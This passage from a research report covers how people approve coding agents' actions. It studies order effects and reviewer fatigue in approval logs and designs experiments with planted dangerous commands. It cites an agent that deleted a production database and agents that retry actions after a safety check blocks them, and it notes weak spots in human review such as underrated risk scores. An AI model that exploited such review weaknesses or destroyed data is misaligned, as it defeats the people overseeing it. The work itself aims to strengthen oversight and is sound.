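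Current products handle approval crudely. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended toward two extremes. Some asked for approval very often, and others relied on automatic checks that users could barely see or control. For example, ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and users could not approve any in advance.

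People commonly avoid frequent prompts by using a button such as "always allow", which is the largest unit of approval. Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions accumulate and that products have no systematic way to narrow them. They cite a case from July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Investigators traced the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

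For the invoice task, a designer could combine approval of a plan with approval of a single action. The user would first approve a short plan, mainly to confirm that the agent had understood the request. The agent could then read and calculate without approval, but would ask again before sending the email. That prompt would state what the attachment contains and repeat the instruction to send only totals. The user would make two decisions instead of twelve, and the second would come after the raw rows were in the file but before the auditor received them. None of these experiments compared such a combination with twelve separate prompts.

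## Can existing approval logs reveal order effects?

Answers to approval prompts can be logged, so a company could look for order effects in decisions its staff have already made. Logs cover real projects and far more decisions than a researcher could pay for. But the order of requests depends on the agent's work and the reviewer's earlier answers, not on chance. Most patterns that an order effect would produce therefore have other possible explanations, which makes logs more useful for finding signs of order effects than for proving them.

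### A regression for logged decisions

The natural starting point is the regression that Chen and colleagues ran on judges, loan officers and umpires. Adapted to approvals, it is

Yₜ = α + βYₜ₋₁ + γPₜ + δRₜ + λAₜ + εₜ.

Yₜ is 1 if the reviewer approves request t and 0 if not, and Yₜ₋₁ is the same for the previous request. P is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled in the session. R is the request's risk, rated from 1 to 10 by someone other than the reviewer. A is the reviewer's usual approval rate for that type of action. α is a constant, and ε covers everything else.

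| Coefficient | Example value | Meaning, with the other variables held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| β | −0.01 | Approval is 1 point less likely after an approval than after a refusal |
| γ | 0.0005 | Approval is 2.5 points more likely after 50 requests than at the start |
| δ | −0.03 | Each extra point of risk makes approval 3 points less likely |
| λ | 1 | The reviewer's usual leniency carries over in full |

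β measures a carry-over effect and γ a position effect only if R and A capture everything else that influences the decision and varies along the queue.

A has to be specific to the type of action because someone who is strict about deletions may approve package installs with little review. An analyst also can't infer how strict people are from their jobs. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action. For six of them, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

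Unlike this linear form, a probit regression can, at least in principle, show whether tired reviewers get worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just require stronger signs of danger before refusing. It can do this because it has the same form as the signal detection model. If H is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, the probability of refusal is Φ(d′H − k), where d′ measures how well reviewers tell the two apart and k measures how strong the signs of danger must be. Letting d′ and k each vary with position would separate the two effects, provided that the labels for H are accurate.

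Even a clean test needs a lot of data. When the true β is close to zero, its standard error is about 1/√N for N decisions, so an analyst would need about 78,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one point. At a 97% approval rate, β can't fall below about −3.1 points, so the analyst would have to look for effects that small.

### Runs of similar actions

Agents work in phases. An agent might read files for twenty steps, edit for ten and then deploy. Refusals will cluster in the phases with more dangerous steps, even if reviewers judge each action only on its merits.

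Suppose that 90% of requests come in long routine stretches, where a reviewer refuses 1%, and 10% come in long risky stretches, where the reviewer refuses 21%. The overall approval rate is 97%. The reviewer approves 97.4% of requests that follow an approval but only 85.0% of those that follow a refusal, because a refusal usually means that the session is in a risky stretch. The regression without R would give a β of about +0.12, even though no decision influenced another. This effect is four times the size of the largest negative effect possible at this approval rate, so the clustering of risky requests could easily hide a real tendency to alternate.

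The phases of an agent's task also distort γ. An agent usually reads before it writes and writes before it sends, so late requests differ from early ones. A reviewer may refuse more at the end of a session only because more of the requests are for emails and deployments.

Chen and colleagues controlled for waves of strong asylum cases using recent decisions by other judges in the same court. A developer's session usually has no second reviewer facing the same stream, so the analysis relies on the risk rating to control for similar clustering. If the rating is crude, β will still include part of that clustering.

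Automatic review adds a stronger form of clustering. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode falls back to manual approvals after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In such a session, a person therefore starts seeing prompts just after the agent has proposed several actions that the check classified as dangerous.

### Agents that respond to a refusal

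A refusal often changes what an agent proposes next, and the agent may retry the same action, whereas a judge's ruling doesn't change who applies for asylum next. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes tests of software that blocks agents' actions when they break a rule. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. If each retry came straight after the block, 130 of the 271 blocked calls (48%) were immediately followed by another. When the software also told the model which requirement was missing, there were 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions, or 28% on the same assumption.

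In a log of human decisions, retries like these would make refusals follow refusals and raise β. An agent that responds to a refusal with something safer would lower β, since the next request deserves approval. Anthropic reports that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user directly. The agent's reaction can therefore bias β in either direction, and the bias may change with the next model.

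Controlling for risk only partly helps here. A Claude Code user who refuses a proposal can type a reason, and the agent may then propose exactly what the user asked for. The user will approve the new proposal because it matches that request, whatever its risk rating.

A better comparison uses reviewers who supervise several agents at once. If a developer refuses a request from one agent and the next prompt comes from another agent on an unrelated project, the refusal can't have changed what the second agent proposed. It is also no evidence about the second request, so it gives the developer no good reason to judge that request differently. Researchers could find these pairs by sorting each person's decisions by time across all their sessions.

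### Reviewers who leave and agents that improve

Reviewers who tire of prompts can switch them off, and the decisions that remain in the log then come from more patient people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that by 750 sessions, Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice as often as newcomers. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Some of the users' oversight had shifted from approving actions to interrupting the agent, which an analysis of approvals would miss.

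An analyst can at least put limits on the distortion. Suppose 100 reviewers start a session with prompts on, and by the 80th action 40 have turned them off. The other 60 refuse 3.5% of the time. Counting the 40 as approving everything gives an overall refusal rate of 2.1%. If the 40 would have been no stricter than the 60, the rate with everyone still reviewing would be between 2.1% and 3.5%. Turning prompts off is also worth studying as an outcome, since an increase after long runs of prompts would itself be an order effect.

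Over months, changes in reviewers are harder to separate from other changes. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Without the success rate, the fall in interventions might look like a sign that staff had stopped paying attention. Public use also changed, with the number of users doubling between January and mid-February 2026. Yu and colleagues faced the same problem with pull requests because they had no direct measure of code quality.

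Comparing early and late prompts within the same day and model version removes most of this problem when studying position in a session. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a reviewer's experience over months, because the agents also improve over that time. To study experience, the analyst needs data from newcomers and veterans who reviewed the same version in the same week.

### Three coin flips

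Short sessions alone can make a log show alternation where none exists. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) demonstrates this with three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, the table gives the share of heads among flips that come right after a head.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | None | Undefined |
| TTH | None | Undefined |
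| THT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six defined shares add up to 2.5, so their average is 5/12, or about 42%, even though the flips are independent. The average is below half because each sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. In HHH, two flips follow a head and both are heads, but HHH counts no more than HTT, where only one flip follows a head. Pooling all the flips that follow a head gives 4 heads out of 8, or half.

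The bias shrinks as sequences get longer, but it grows with the length of the streak. In 100 fair flips, the expected share of heads on flips that follow five heads in a row is about 35%. Miller and Sanjurjo found this bias in a 1985 study that had concluded basketball players don't have hot streaks. After they corrected for it, the same data showed significant evidence of streaks.

A team would make the same mistake if it calculated, for each session, the share of decisions following a refusal that were also refusals, and then averaged those shares. Suppose a reviewer refuses 3% of requests at random, in sessions of 20. Only sessions with a refusal before the last request have such a share, and the average across them would be about 1.7%, so the reviewer would seem to avoid refusing twice in a row.

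Pooling all the decisions avoids this, but it mixes lenient and strict reviewers, which pushes β up. The standard remedy is a reviewer fixed effect, a separate constant for each reviewer. This in effect compares each decision with the reviewer's own average, which overcorrects and creates false alternation. If earlier decisions have no influence and each reviewer has n decisions in the log, the estimate of β is about −1/(n − 1).

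| Decisions per reviewer | False estimate of β |
|---|---|
| 3 | −50 points |
| 20 | −5.3 points |
| 100 | −1.0 points |
| 1,000 | −0.1 points |

With 20 decisions per person, the false effect is larger than the 3.3-point effect Chen and colleagues found among asylum judges. Those judges averaged about 420 decisions each, so fixed effects would have added only about 0.2 points, and the estimates were similar with and without them.

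Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in their main estimates by leaving the current decision out of each judge's average. For approvals, A could be the reviewer's approval rate in all their other sessions. An average based on a few decisions measures leniency imprecisely, so some upward bias in β remains. Fixed effects bias β downward, so it makes sense to run both versions when records are short.

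Another check is to shuffle the decisions within each session a few thousand times and estimate β each time. Small-sample bias affects the real and shuffled orders alike, so comparing their estimates removes it. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of clustering, because shuffling also breaks up the stretches of risky actions.

### What a log has to record

Anthropic's guide to monitoring Claude Code lists the data the program can export about each permission decision. The list covers more than an analyst might expect, but it omits several details that matter for studying order effects.

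| What the analysis needs | What Claude Code can export |
|---|---|
| Every request, in order | A time for each decision, and a counter that restarts with the program |
| Who or what decided | A source code that separates people from automatic decisions |
| When the prompt appeared and when the reviewer answered | The time spent waiting for the user, in a tracing feature that is off by default |
| The exact text on the screen | The command and its description, only if the organization turns this on |
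| The answers on offer | The answer chosen, not the list of choices |
| What happened afterwards | Whether the action ran successfully, but nothing for refused actions |

If a user allows file edits for the rest of a session, Claude Code records the decision source for later edits as "config", the same value it uses for harmless actions that never needed a prompt. An analyst can't tell from that value how many prompts the user's earlier answer removed. The accept-or-reject field also counts a prompt that the user dismissed without answering as a rejection.

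The meaning of a log entry can also change between software versions. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded a failed prompt request as a refusal by the user. Since then, it has recorded these failures as "config". Recorded refusals could therefore fall on the day of the upgrade even if people review actions the same way as before.

Waiting time is a poor measure of reading time. A reviewer who takes ten minutes to respond may have been studying the command or may have been away from the screen. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read a forty-line script in half a second.

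A log of prompts also has to include the requests that a rule or an automatic check settled without a person seeing them. Otherwise, the analyst can't tell whether a reviewer became more lenient or the requests that reached the reviewer became safer.

The risk rating should come from someone who can see what the agent has done so far, since that can change an action's merits, but not any of the reviewer's decisions. Software can produce ratings at scale. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million actions from 1 to 10, where 1 means that an error would have no consequences. Groups of actions that deployed fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer logs from Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, include the verdict of an automatic check, which could serve as a rough rating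 where it exists. But if the check treats earlier approvals as consent, it would build an order effect into the rating.

Outcomes can't replace the rating because only approved actions have them. An approved deletion may turn out to have destroyed something, but the log can't show whether refusing a deletion was right. Running refused actions on a disposable copy of the project would provide some of the missing outcomes.

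Large public records of agent sessions already exist. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers, with two million agent actions. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. The dataset is therefore useful for studying how people react to agents, but correcting an action afterwards is a different decision from approving or rejecting it beforehand.

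### Auditing the reviewer's state

Companies that train language models have a similar problem with preference data. Paid raters choose the better of two answers, and the model learns from their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit such data for the effects of stress and distressing material. They call a sustained change in a rater's condition during the work a "rater state shift". When the recorded choice reflects that condition rather than a stable judgment of the answers, they call it a "rater state confound". The paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan but has no results yet.

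Preference data usually lack the history needed to test the idea directly, such as what else the rater had seen, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent items as a proxy for exposure, and gaps between time stamps to estimate where sessions began and ended. They also suggest looking for sudden changes in the ratings around the introduction of a new rulebook or model version.

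Their hypothesis gains support if ratings drift within sessions, the drift persists after controlling for topic, model version and rules, and it varies with the measures of exposure. If the drift disappears under those controls, the hypothesis loses support. They acknowledge that even a drift that meets all three conditions would not identify the cause. Their planned pilot study would only check whether their measures of models' writing style are reliable. Testing the raters themselves requires either companies' private records or a controlled experiment.

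Under the framework, collecting more judgments also does not remove bias. If 20% of judgments come from raters in an altered state, and that state shifts their choices by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points regardless of the size of the dataset. Similarity between raters also makes the estimate less certain than the number of judgments suggests. N judgments in clusters of n, with a correlation of ρ within each cluster, are equivalent to only N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. For approvals, the cluster would be the reviewer. With a ρ of 0.05, a log of 100,000 prompts from 100 people would estimate the average approval rate about as precisely as 2,000 independent decisions.

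Approval logs suit this kind of audit better than most preference data because they usually identify the user and the session. For each request, an analyst could calculate the number of prompts since the last 20-minute gap, the share of risky requests among the last 20, and the number of agents running at once. If reviewers tire, the approval rate for equally risky requests should rise with the number of prompts and fall back after a gap. Learning about the agent would explain the rise but not the fall, because developers would still remember after a break how reliable the agent had been.

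## How should an experiment on queue order be designed?

An experimenter can randomise the order of requests so that reviewers see equally risky requests both early and late in the queue. The simplest design moves a single request, and the most demanding ones rearrange the whole queue.

### Moving one dangerous request

To test whether reviewers catch less after many prompts, a researcher can add a seeded test item, which is a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, to every reviewer's queue. Before the session starts, a computer randomly places the item early or late in the queue.

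Anthropic's experiment was close to this, but only testers who kept going could see the dangerous command late. A researcher can largely solve that problem by giving everyone 60 prompts, having a computer place the dangerous command at either the 6th or the 56th, and comparing only the people who finish all 60. An impatient person who quits at the 30th prompt is then excluded whichever position the computer chose, so the two groups stay alike. This works only if the dangerous command doesn't make people quit, so participants shouldn't learn how they did until the end.

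Two queue positions are enough to detect a decline but can't show its shape. Spreading the test evenly over the queue would show the shape but would take about three times as many people to detect the same straight-line decline.

The late test also follows a longer run of harmless prompts, so the result combines the effect of position with the effect of the run. A company deciding whether to shorten its queues may not need to separate the two effects, because its real queues also contain long harmless runs.

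### Opposite orders for two reviewers

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether two people who both check every item in breast screening catch more when they start from opposite ends. They randomly assigned each batch to one of four groups.

| Comparison | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | Forward | Forward |
| Same order | Reverse | Reverse |
| Opposite orders | Forward | Reverse |
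| Opposite orders | Reverse | Forward |

Normally both readers go through a batch forward. Including a group in which both go in reverse prevents anyone who sees a reversed batch from knowing which way their colleague is reading it.

To check whether a fresh reader catches what a tired one misses, they also counted disagreements between the two readers. If that explanation is right, the readers should disagree more often when they use opposite orders. A rise in detection without a rise in disagreement would have suggested another cause.

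The same design would work for a batch of unrelated approval requests. In a batch of 40, the request that comes third for one reviewer comes 38th for the other, so the researcher can compare decisions on the same request near the start and near the end. The reviewers must not see each other's answers. Requests from a single task won't work because their order can't be reversed. For example, an agent can't deploy a fix before writing it.

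Reversing a queue also changes which request comes before each one. A request that followed a file read in one direction may follow a deletion in the other, so this design mixes position effects with carry-over effects.

### Balancing what comes before what

A balanced crossover controls which request follows which. Take four requests from unrelated projects: A runs a test suite, B edits a source file, C installs a package and D deletes old branches from a shared server. Each reviewer answers all four, in one of these orders:

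| Order | Which request comes directly before which |
|---|---|
| ABDC | A before B, B before D, D before C |
| BCAD | B before C, C before A, A before D |
| CDBA | C before D, D before B, B before A |
| DACB | D before A, A before C, C before B |

In a balanced set of orders, every request appears once in each position and immediately follows every other request exactly once. A rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) also puts each request in every position, but B immediately follows A in three of the four orders and A never immediately follows B.

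Each reviewer answers all four requests, so a strict reviewer affects them all equally. But in the four orders, D comes second only immediately after C, third only immediately after B and fourth only immediately after A. To separate position from carry-over, the analyst therefore has to assume that position affects all four requests in the same way. Using all 24 possible orders removes the need for that assumption, because D then appears in each later position immediately after each of the other three requests.

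The letters can also stand for four screen designs or four blocks of prompts. Crossovers work best with requests that reasonable people might answer either way, because a person who has just spotted a glaring danger will probably start looking for another.

### Crossing the length of the run with the last request

To learn why answers change, a researcher can vary how many prompts come before the test item and what comes immediately before it. For example, the test item could follow 5 or 40 routine prompts and then one of three requests, which makes six groups. The possible explanations for why answers change predict different results for the three requests.

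| Request just before the test item | Likely answer | Gambler's fallacy | Contrast | Consistency with the last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine file read | Approve | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Alarming command that the user asked for | Approve | No change | Fewer refusals | No change |
| Clearly dangerous command | Refuse | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | More refusals |

The alarming but legitimate command separates contrast from the gambler's fallacy, because reviewers approve it but it still makes the next request look mild. All three requests should come from a different project than the test item, so that they provide no real evidence about it.

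The computer can randomly assign the preceding request but not the reviewer's answer to it. People who refuse that request are probably stricter in general, so comparing refusers with approvers would bring back the bias that random assignment removes. The analysis should instead compare people by the request they received. Running a pilot first helps to find requests that nearly everyone answers the same way. It may be hard to find a dangerous request that nearly everyone refuses, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the one they were shown.

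An experiment can also test whether a long run of prompts changes how the preceding request affects the current decision. Even with only two run lengths and two kinds of preceding request, detecting this interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

### Rearranging the whole queue

A company may care less about the cause than about which arrangement leads reviewers to approve the fewest harmful actions. It can compare queues that put the riskiest requests first, put them last or shuffle them. Each reviewer could work under each arrangement for a week at a time, with the order of the arrangements randomized. A day would be too short for reviewers to notice that the risky requests always come first and start skimming the rest.

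Some test items should have risk scores that are too low. When scoring software underrates a dangerous action, sorting by risk puts it at the end of the queue, where a reviewer who trusts the sorting is least likely to look.

The same method can compare single prompts with bundles. Half the reviewers might see the twelve steps of the invoice task as twelve prompts, and the other half as three bundles. The analyst should score each action rather than each answer, because one answer can cover several actions.

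### Replayed sessions and live agents

Because agents react to refusals, two reviewers who start with the same agent soon face different requests. To prevent this, the researcher can record agents at work once and replay the same requests to every reviewer, regardless of how they answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* used a similar approach, in which everyone supervised the same scripted day.

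Replay is less realistic because reviewers can't redirect the agent, face no consequences for a bad approval, and have to judge requests against instructions that someone else wrote. If all the requests come from one session, the recording may soon conflict with the reviewer's answers, for instance when the agent tests an edit that the reviewer refused. Taking the requests from many sessions, with a short summary of each task, avoids this conflict but makes the work more disjointed than supervising one agent.

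*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how to run an experiment on live agents instead. At each eligible step, a computer randomly decides whether to intervene, for example by having the agent's proposed call reviewed before it runs. A review can change what the agent does next and how many more steps it takes, so the researchers compare final results, such as whether a customer-service agent completed its task, rather than individual steps. For customer-service agents, they estimate that reviewing several kinds of order-handling call made success more likely.

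The effect of one review also depends on whether later steps are reviewed. Sawarni and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect of reviewing an order cancellation when later reviews are still random from the effect when no later step is reviewed. A third quantity is the gain from a policy of reviewing every cancellation rather than reviewing nothing.

Replay is better for testing whether order changes an answer because it keeps the request the same. A live experiment can then show whether the changed answers affect the finished work.

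### Making the test items believable

Airports have shown screeners fake threats during real work for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the fake threat removed.

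Screeners don't always find the fakes realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the threat to a bag. A fake command likewise has to suit its session. For example, a request to delete a payments database would stand out in a session about a website's fonts. Before the experiment, developers who aren't taking part should try to pick out the fake requests from a mix of fake and real ones.

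The experiment also needs harmless test items. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system for checked luggage that displays complete stored images of bags. Its designers combined each bomb with eight bags of varying difficulty and also stored each bag without the bomb, so half of the test images were harmless and the researchers could count false alarms. Counting them matters because screeners differ in how readily they raise the alarm. Among the cabin-baggage screeners in the same paper, the rate of alarms when no fake threat was present ranged from 0% to 19%.

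For approvals, each dangerous command could be paired with a harmless one that differs in one detail. The dangerous command might delete a branch on the team's server, and the harmless one a branch on the developer's own computer. At least three people should label the risk of each item without knowing where it will appear in the queue or how anyone answered it. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software should change only the text on the screen.

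Test items also raise the base rate of harmful requests. One in 60 is 1.7%, within the airports' range. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends that future studies vary the base rate. Planting more harmful requests per person makes an experiment cheaper, but people then learn to expect them.

### Testing people without punishing them

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for people who approve agents' actions at financial institutions. Software would periodically insert a harmless but materially wrong proposal, stop it before it took effect and record whether the reviewer caught it. The results would help decide how a bank may describe its agent. If reviewers approve reflexively, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

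Hsu and colleagues warn that such tests need calibration, labor protections and safeguards against punitive use. They also leave open whether the tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared 728 airport screeners' responses to 1.2 million fake threats with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past many of the same screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners did better on the fakes than on the covert tests, where they found 79% of the items. Scores on fakes can help to compare people or periods, but they overstate how many real threats people would catch. Scores also rose over the study's four years, perhaps because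 screeners came to recognise the stored images, so researchers should retire test items regularly.

Judging an individual takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 tests per person, and higher values are advisable if a score has consequences for the person. The standard formula they used gives a reliability of only about 0.19 for ten tests, so an employer's ranking of reviewers on ten planted prompts would mostly reflect chance.

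Airport screeners know that they will be tested but not when, and employees who approve agents' actions should know the same. Knowing this probably makes people more alert. If the effect is equal across groups, it distorts the overall detection rate more than the comparison between groups, though the extra alertness could also hide a decline in detection.

In a separate experiment with volunteers, the consent form can say that the study records decisions and that the researcher will explain its full purpose at the end. An ethics committee should approve the plan, because the prompts mislead people. (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had participants' consent but no access to such a committee.) Afterwards, the researcher should show each participant the planted prompt, confirm that nothing dangerous ran, ask whether they had suspected a test,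 and let them withdraw their data.

Blinding should extend to the analysis. The statistician can work with groups labeled X and Y and learn which is which only after the analysis code is final.

### What to measure

The overall approval rate would reveal almost nothing. If detection fell from 17% to 5%, with one test in 60 prompts, the approval rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. An experiment needs at least four outcomes:

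- **Detection:** refusals of the dangerous test items.
- **False alarms:** refusals of harmless items, reported separately for the twins and the ordinary requests.
- **Time:** the seconds between the appearance of a prompt and the answer, with a rule for absences that the researcher sets in advance.
- **Downstream harm:** the damage that the approved actions cause, and the useful work that refusals prevent.

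To estimate d′ and the decision threshold, the researcher has to measure both detection and false alarms. In a replay, the researcher can measure harm by running each action once on a disposable copy of its project and adding up the damage from the actions each person approved. With a live agent, the researcher has to inspect the finished project, since one refusal may have changed everything the agent did afterward.

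*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also measured people's confidence and understanding. In a study of queue order, such questions should come at the end, because answering them after every prompt would interrupt the routine that may cause habituation.

### How many people?

Suppose that the refusal rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

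n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent decisions. The same formula works for approval rates.

| Difference to detect | Decisions per group |
|---|---|
| Detection of 17% or 5% | 106 |
| Detection of 17% or 11% | 524 |
| False alarms of 3% or 0.5% | 431 |
| Approval of 50% or 46.7% | About 3,600 |

If each person takes one test, the first row corresponds to 106 people per group. That number assumes the whole fall in Anthropic's experiment is real. Detecting a fall half as large takes five times as many people.

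The last row is for detecting a shift of 3.3 percentage points, the effect that Chen and colleagues found among asylum judges, when people approve about half of requests. The experiment doesn't need 3,600 people per group, because each person can make many decisions. But one person's decisions are correlated, so the researcher should multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between them.

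If each person makes 40 decisions and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, so each group needs about 10,600 decisions from 266 people. Asking for 400 decisions each would only reduce that to 189 people, and no number of decisions per person could bring it below 180. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues needed to increase their sample by only 9%, because they randomised batches of about 40 women and the correlation within a batch was around 0.002. Differences in strictness between reviewers are likely to matter much more.

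In a crossover design, each person makes decisions under both conditions, so differences in strictness between people cancel out. With 20 decisions per person in each condition, about 171 people are enough in total, instead of 532. This assumes that the effect is similar for everyone and that the first condition doesn't influence behavior in the second.

Repeating the danger test on the same person is less attractive. If a person's results have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, four tests of one person provide about as much information as one test each of two people. By the fourth test, the person has probably also worked out what the study is about.

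### A model preregistration

A preregistration is a public plan that researchers file before collecting data, so that they can't choose their analysis to suit the results. It should also specify how participants will be recruited. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* was preregistered, but recruitment later continued for only one of its three conditions. The later participants might have differed from the earlier ones, so the paper repeated the main comparison without the later group and found a similar result.

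The plan should also include a commitment to share the materials, as *Artefacts Package* (2022) does for the experiment on file order in code review. The following example changes the queue position of one dangerous request and adds a matching harmless request to measure false alarms.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Do reviewers refuse a dangerous command less often after 55 approval prompts than after 5? |
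| Prediction | The refusal rate will be lower after 55 prompts. The test is two-sided. |
| Participants | Recruit 1,170 professional developers who have used a coding agent. A computer assigns them to two equal groups throughout recruitment. Everyone who finishes gets the same pay. |
| Task | Each person answers 60 prompts replayed from recorded sessions on unrelated projects, with a short summary of each task. |
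| Test items | Write 12 dangerous commands, each with a harmless twin that differs in one detail. Three security engineers label all requests without knowing their positions. Other developers check that the test items don't stand out. |
| Early group | The dangerous command comes 6th, and the harmless twin of a different command comes 56th. |
| Late group | The harmless twin comes 6th, and the dangerous command comes 56th. |
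| Other prompts | The remaining 58 are harmless and appear in a new random order for each person. |
| Main outcome | Whether the person refuses the dangerous command. |
| Other outcomes | Refusals of the twin and of ordinary requests, time per prompt, and damage when the approved actions run on disposable copies. |
| Sample size | With 524 finishers per group, the study has 80% power to detect a fall from 17% to 11%. Recruiting 585 per group allows for 10% to quit. Nobody analyses the results early. |
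| Main analysis | Compare the two refusal rates among people who finish all 60 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval. The analyst doesn't know which group is which. |
| Further checks | Fit a logistic regression that allows for differences between commands. Repeat the comparison with everyone who started, counting unanswered tests first as approvals and then as refusals. Compare how many people quit in each group. |
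| Interpretation | Use detection and false alarms to estimate d′ and the threshold for each group. If the interval includes both zero and a fall of 6 points, call the result inconclusive. |
| Known limits | The late test also follows a longer harmless run. The early group meets a danger before its twin, which may make it more cautious. Participants have no project of their own at stake. |
| Ethics | Obtain committee approval and consent. No dangerous command runs. Explain the test afterwards, allow people to withdraw their data, and give no individual scores to employers. |
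| Sharing | Publish the prompts, labels, code and anonymous decisions. |
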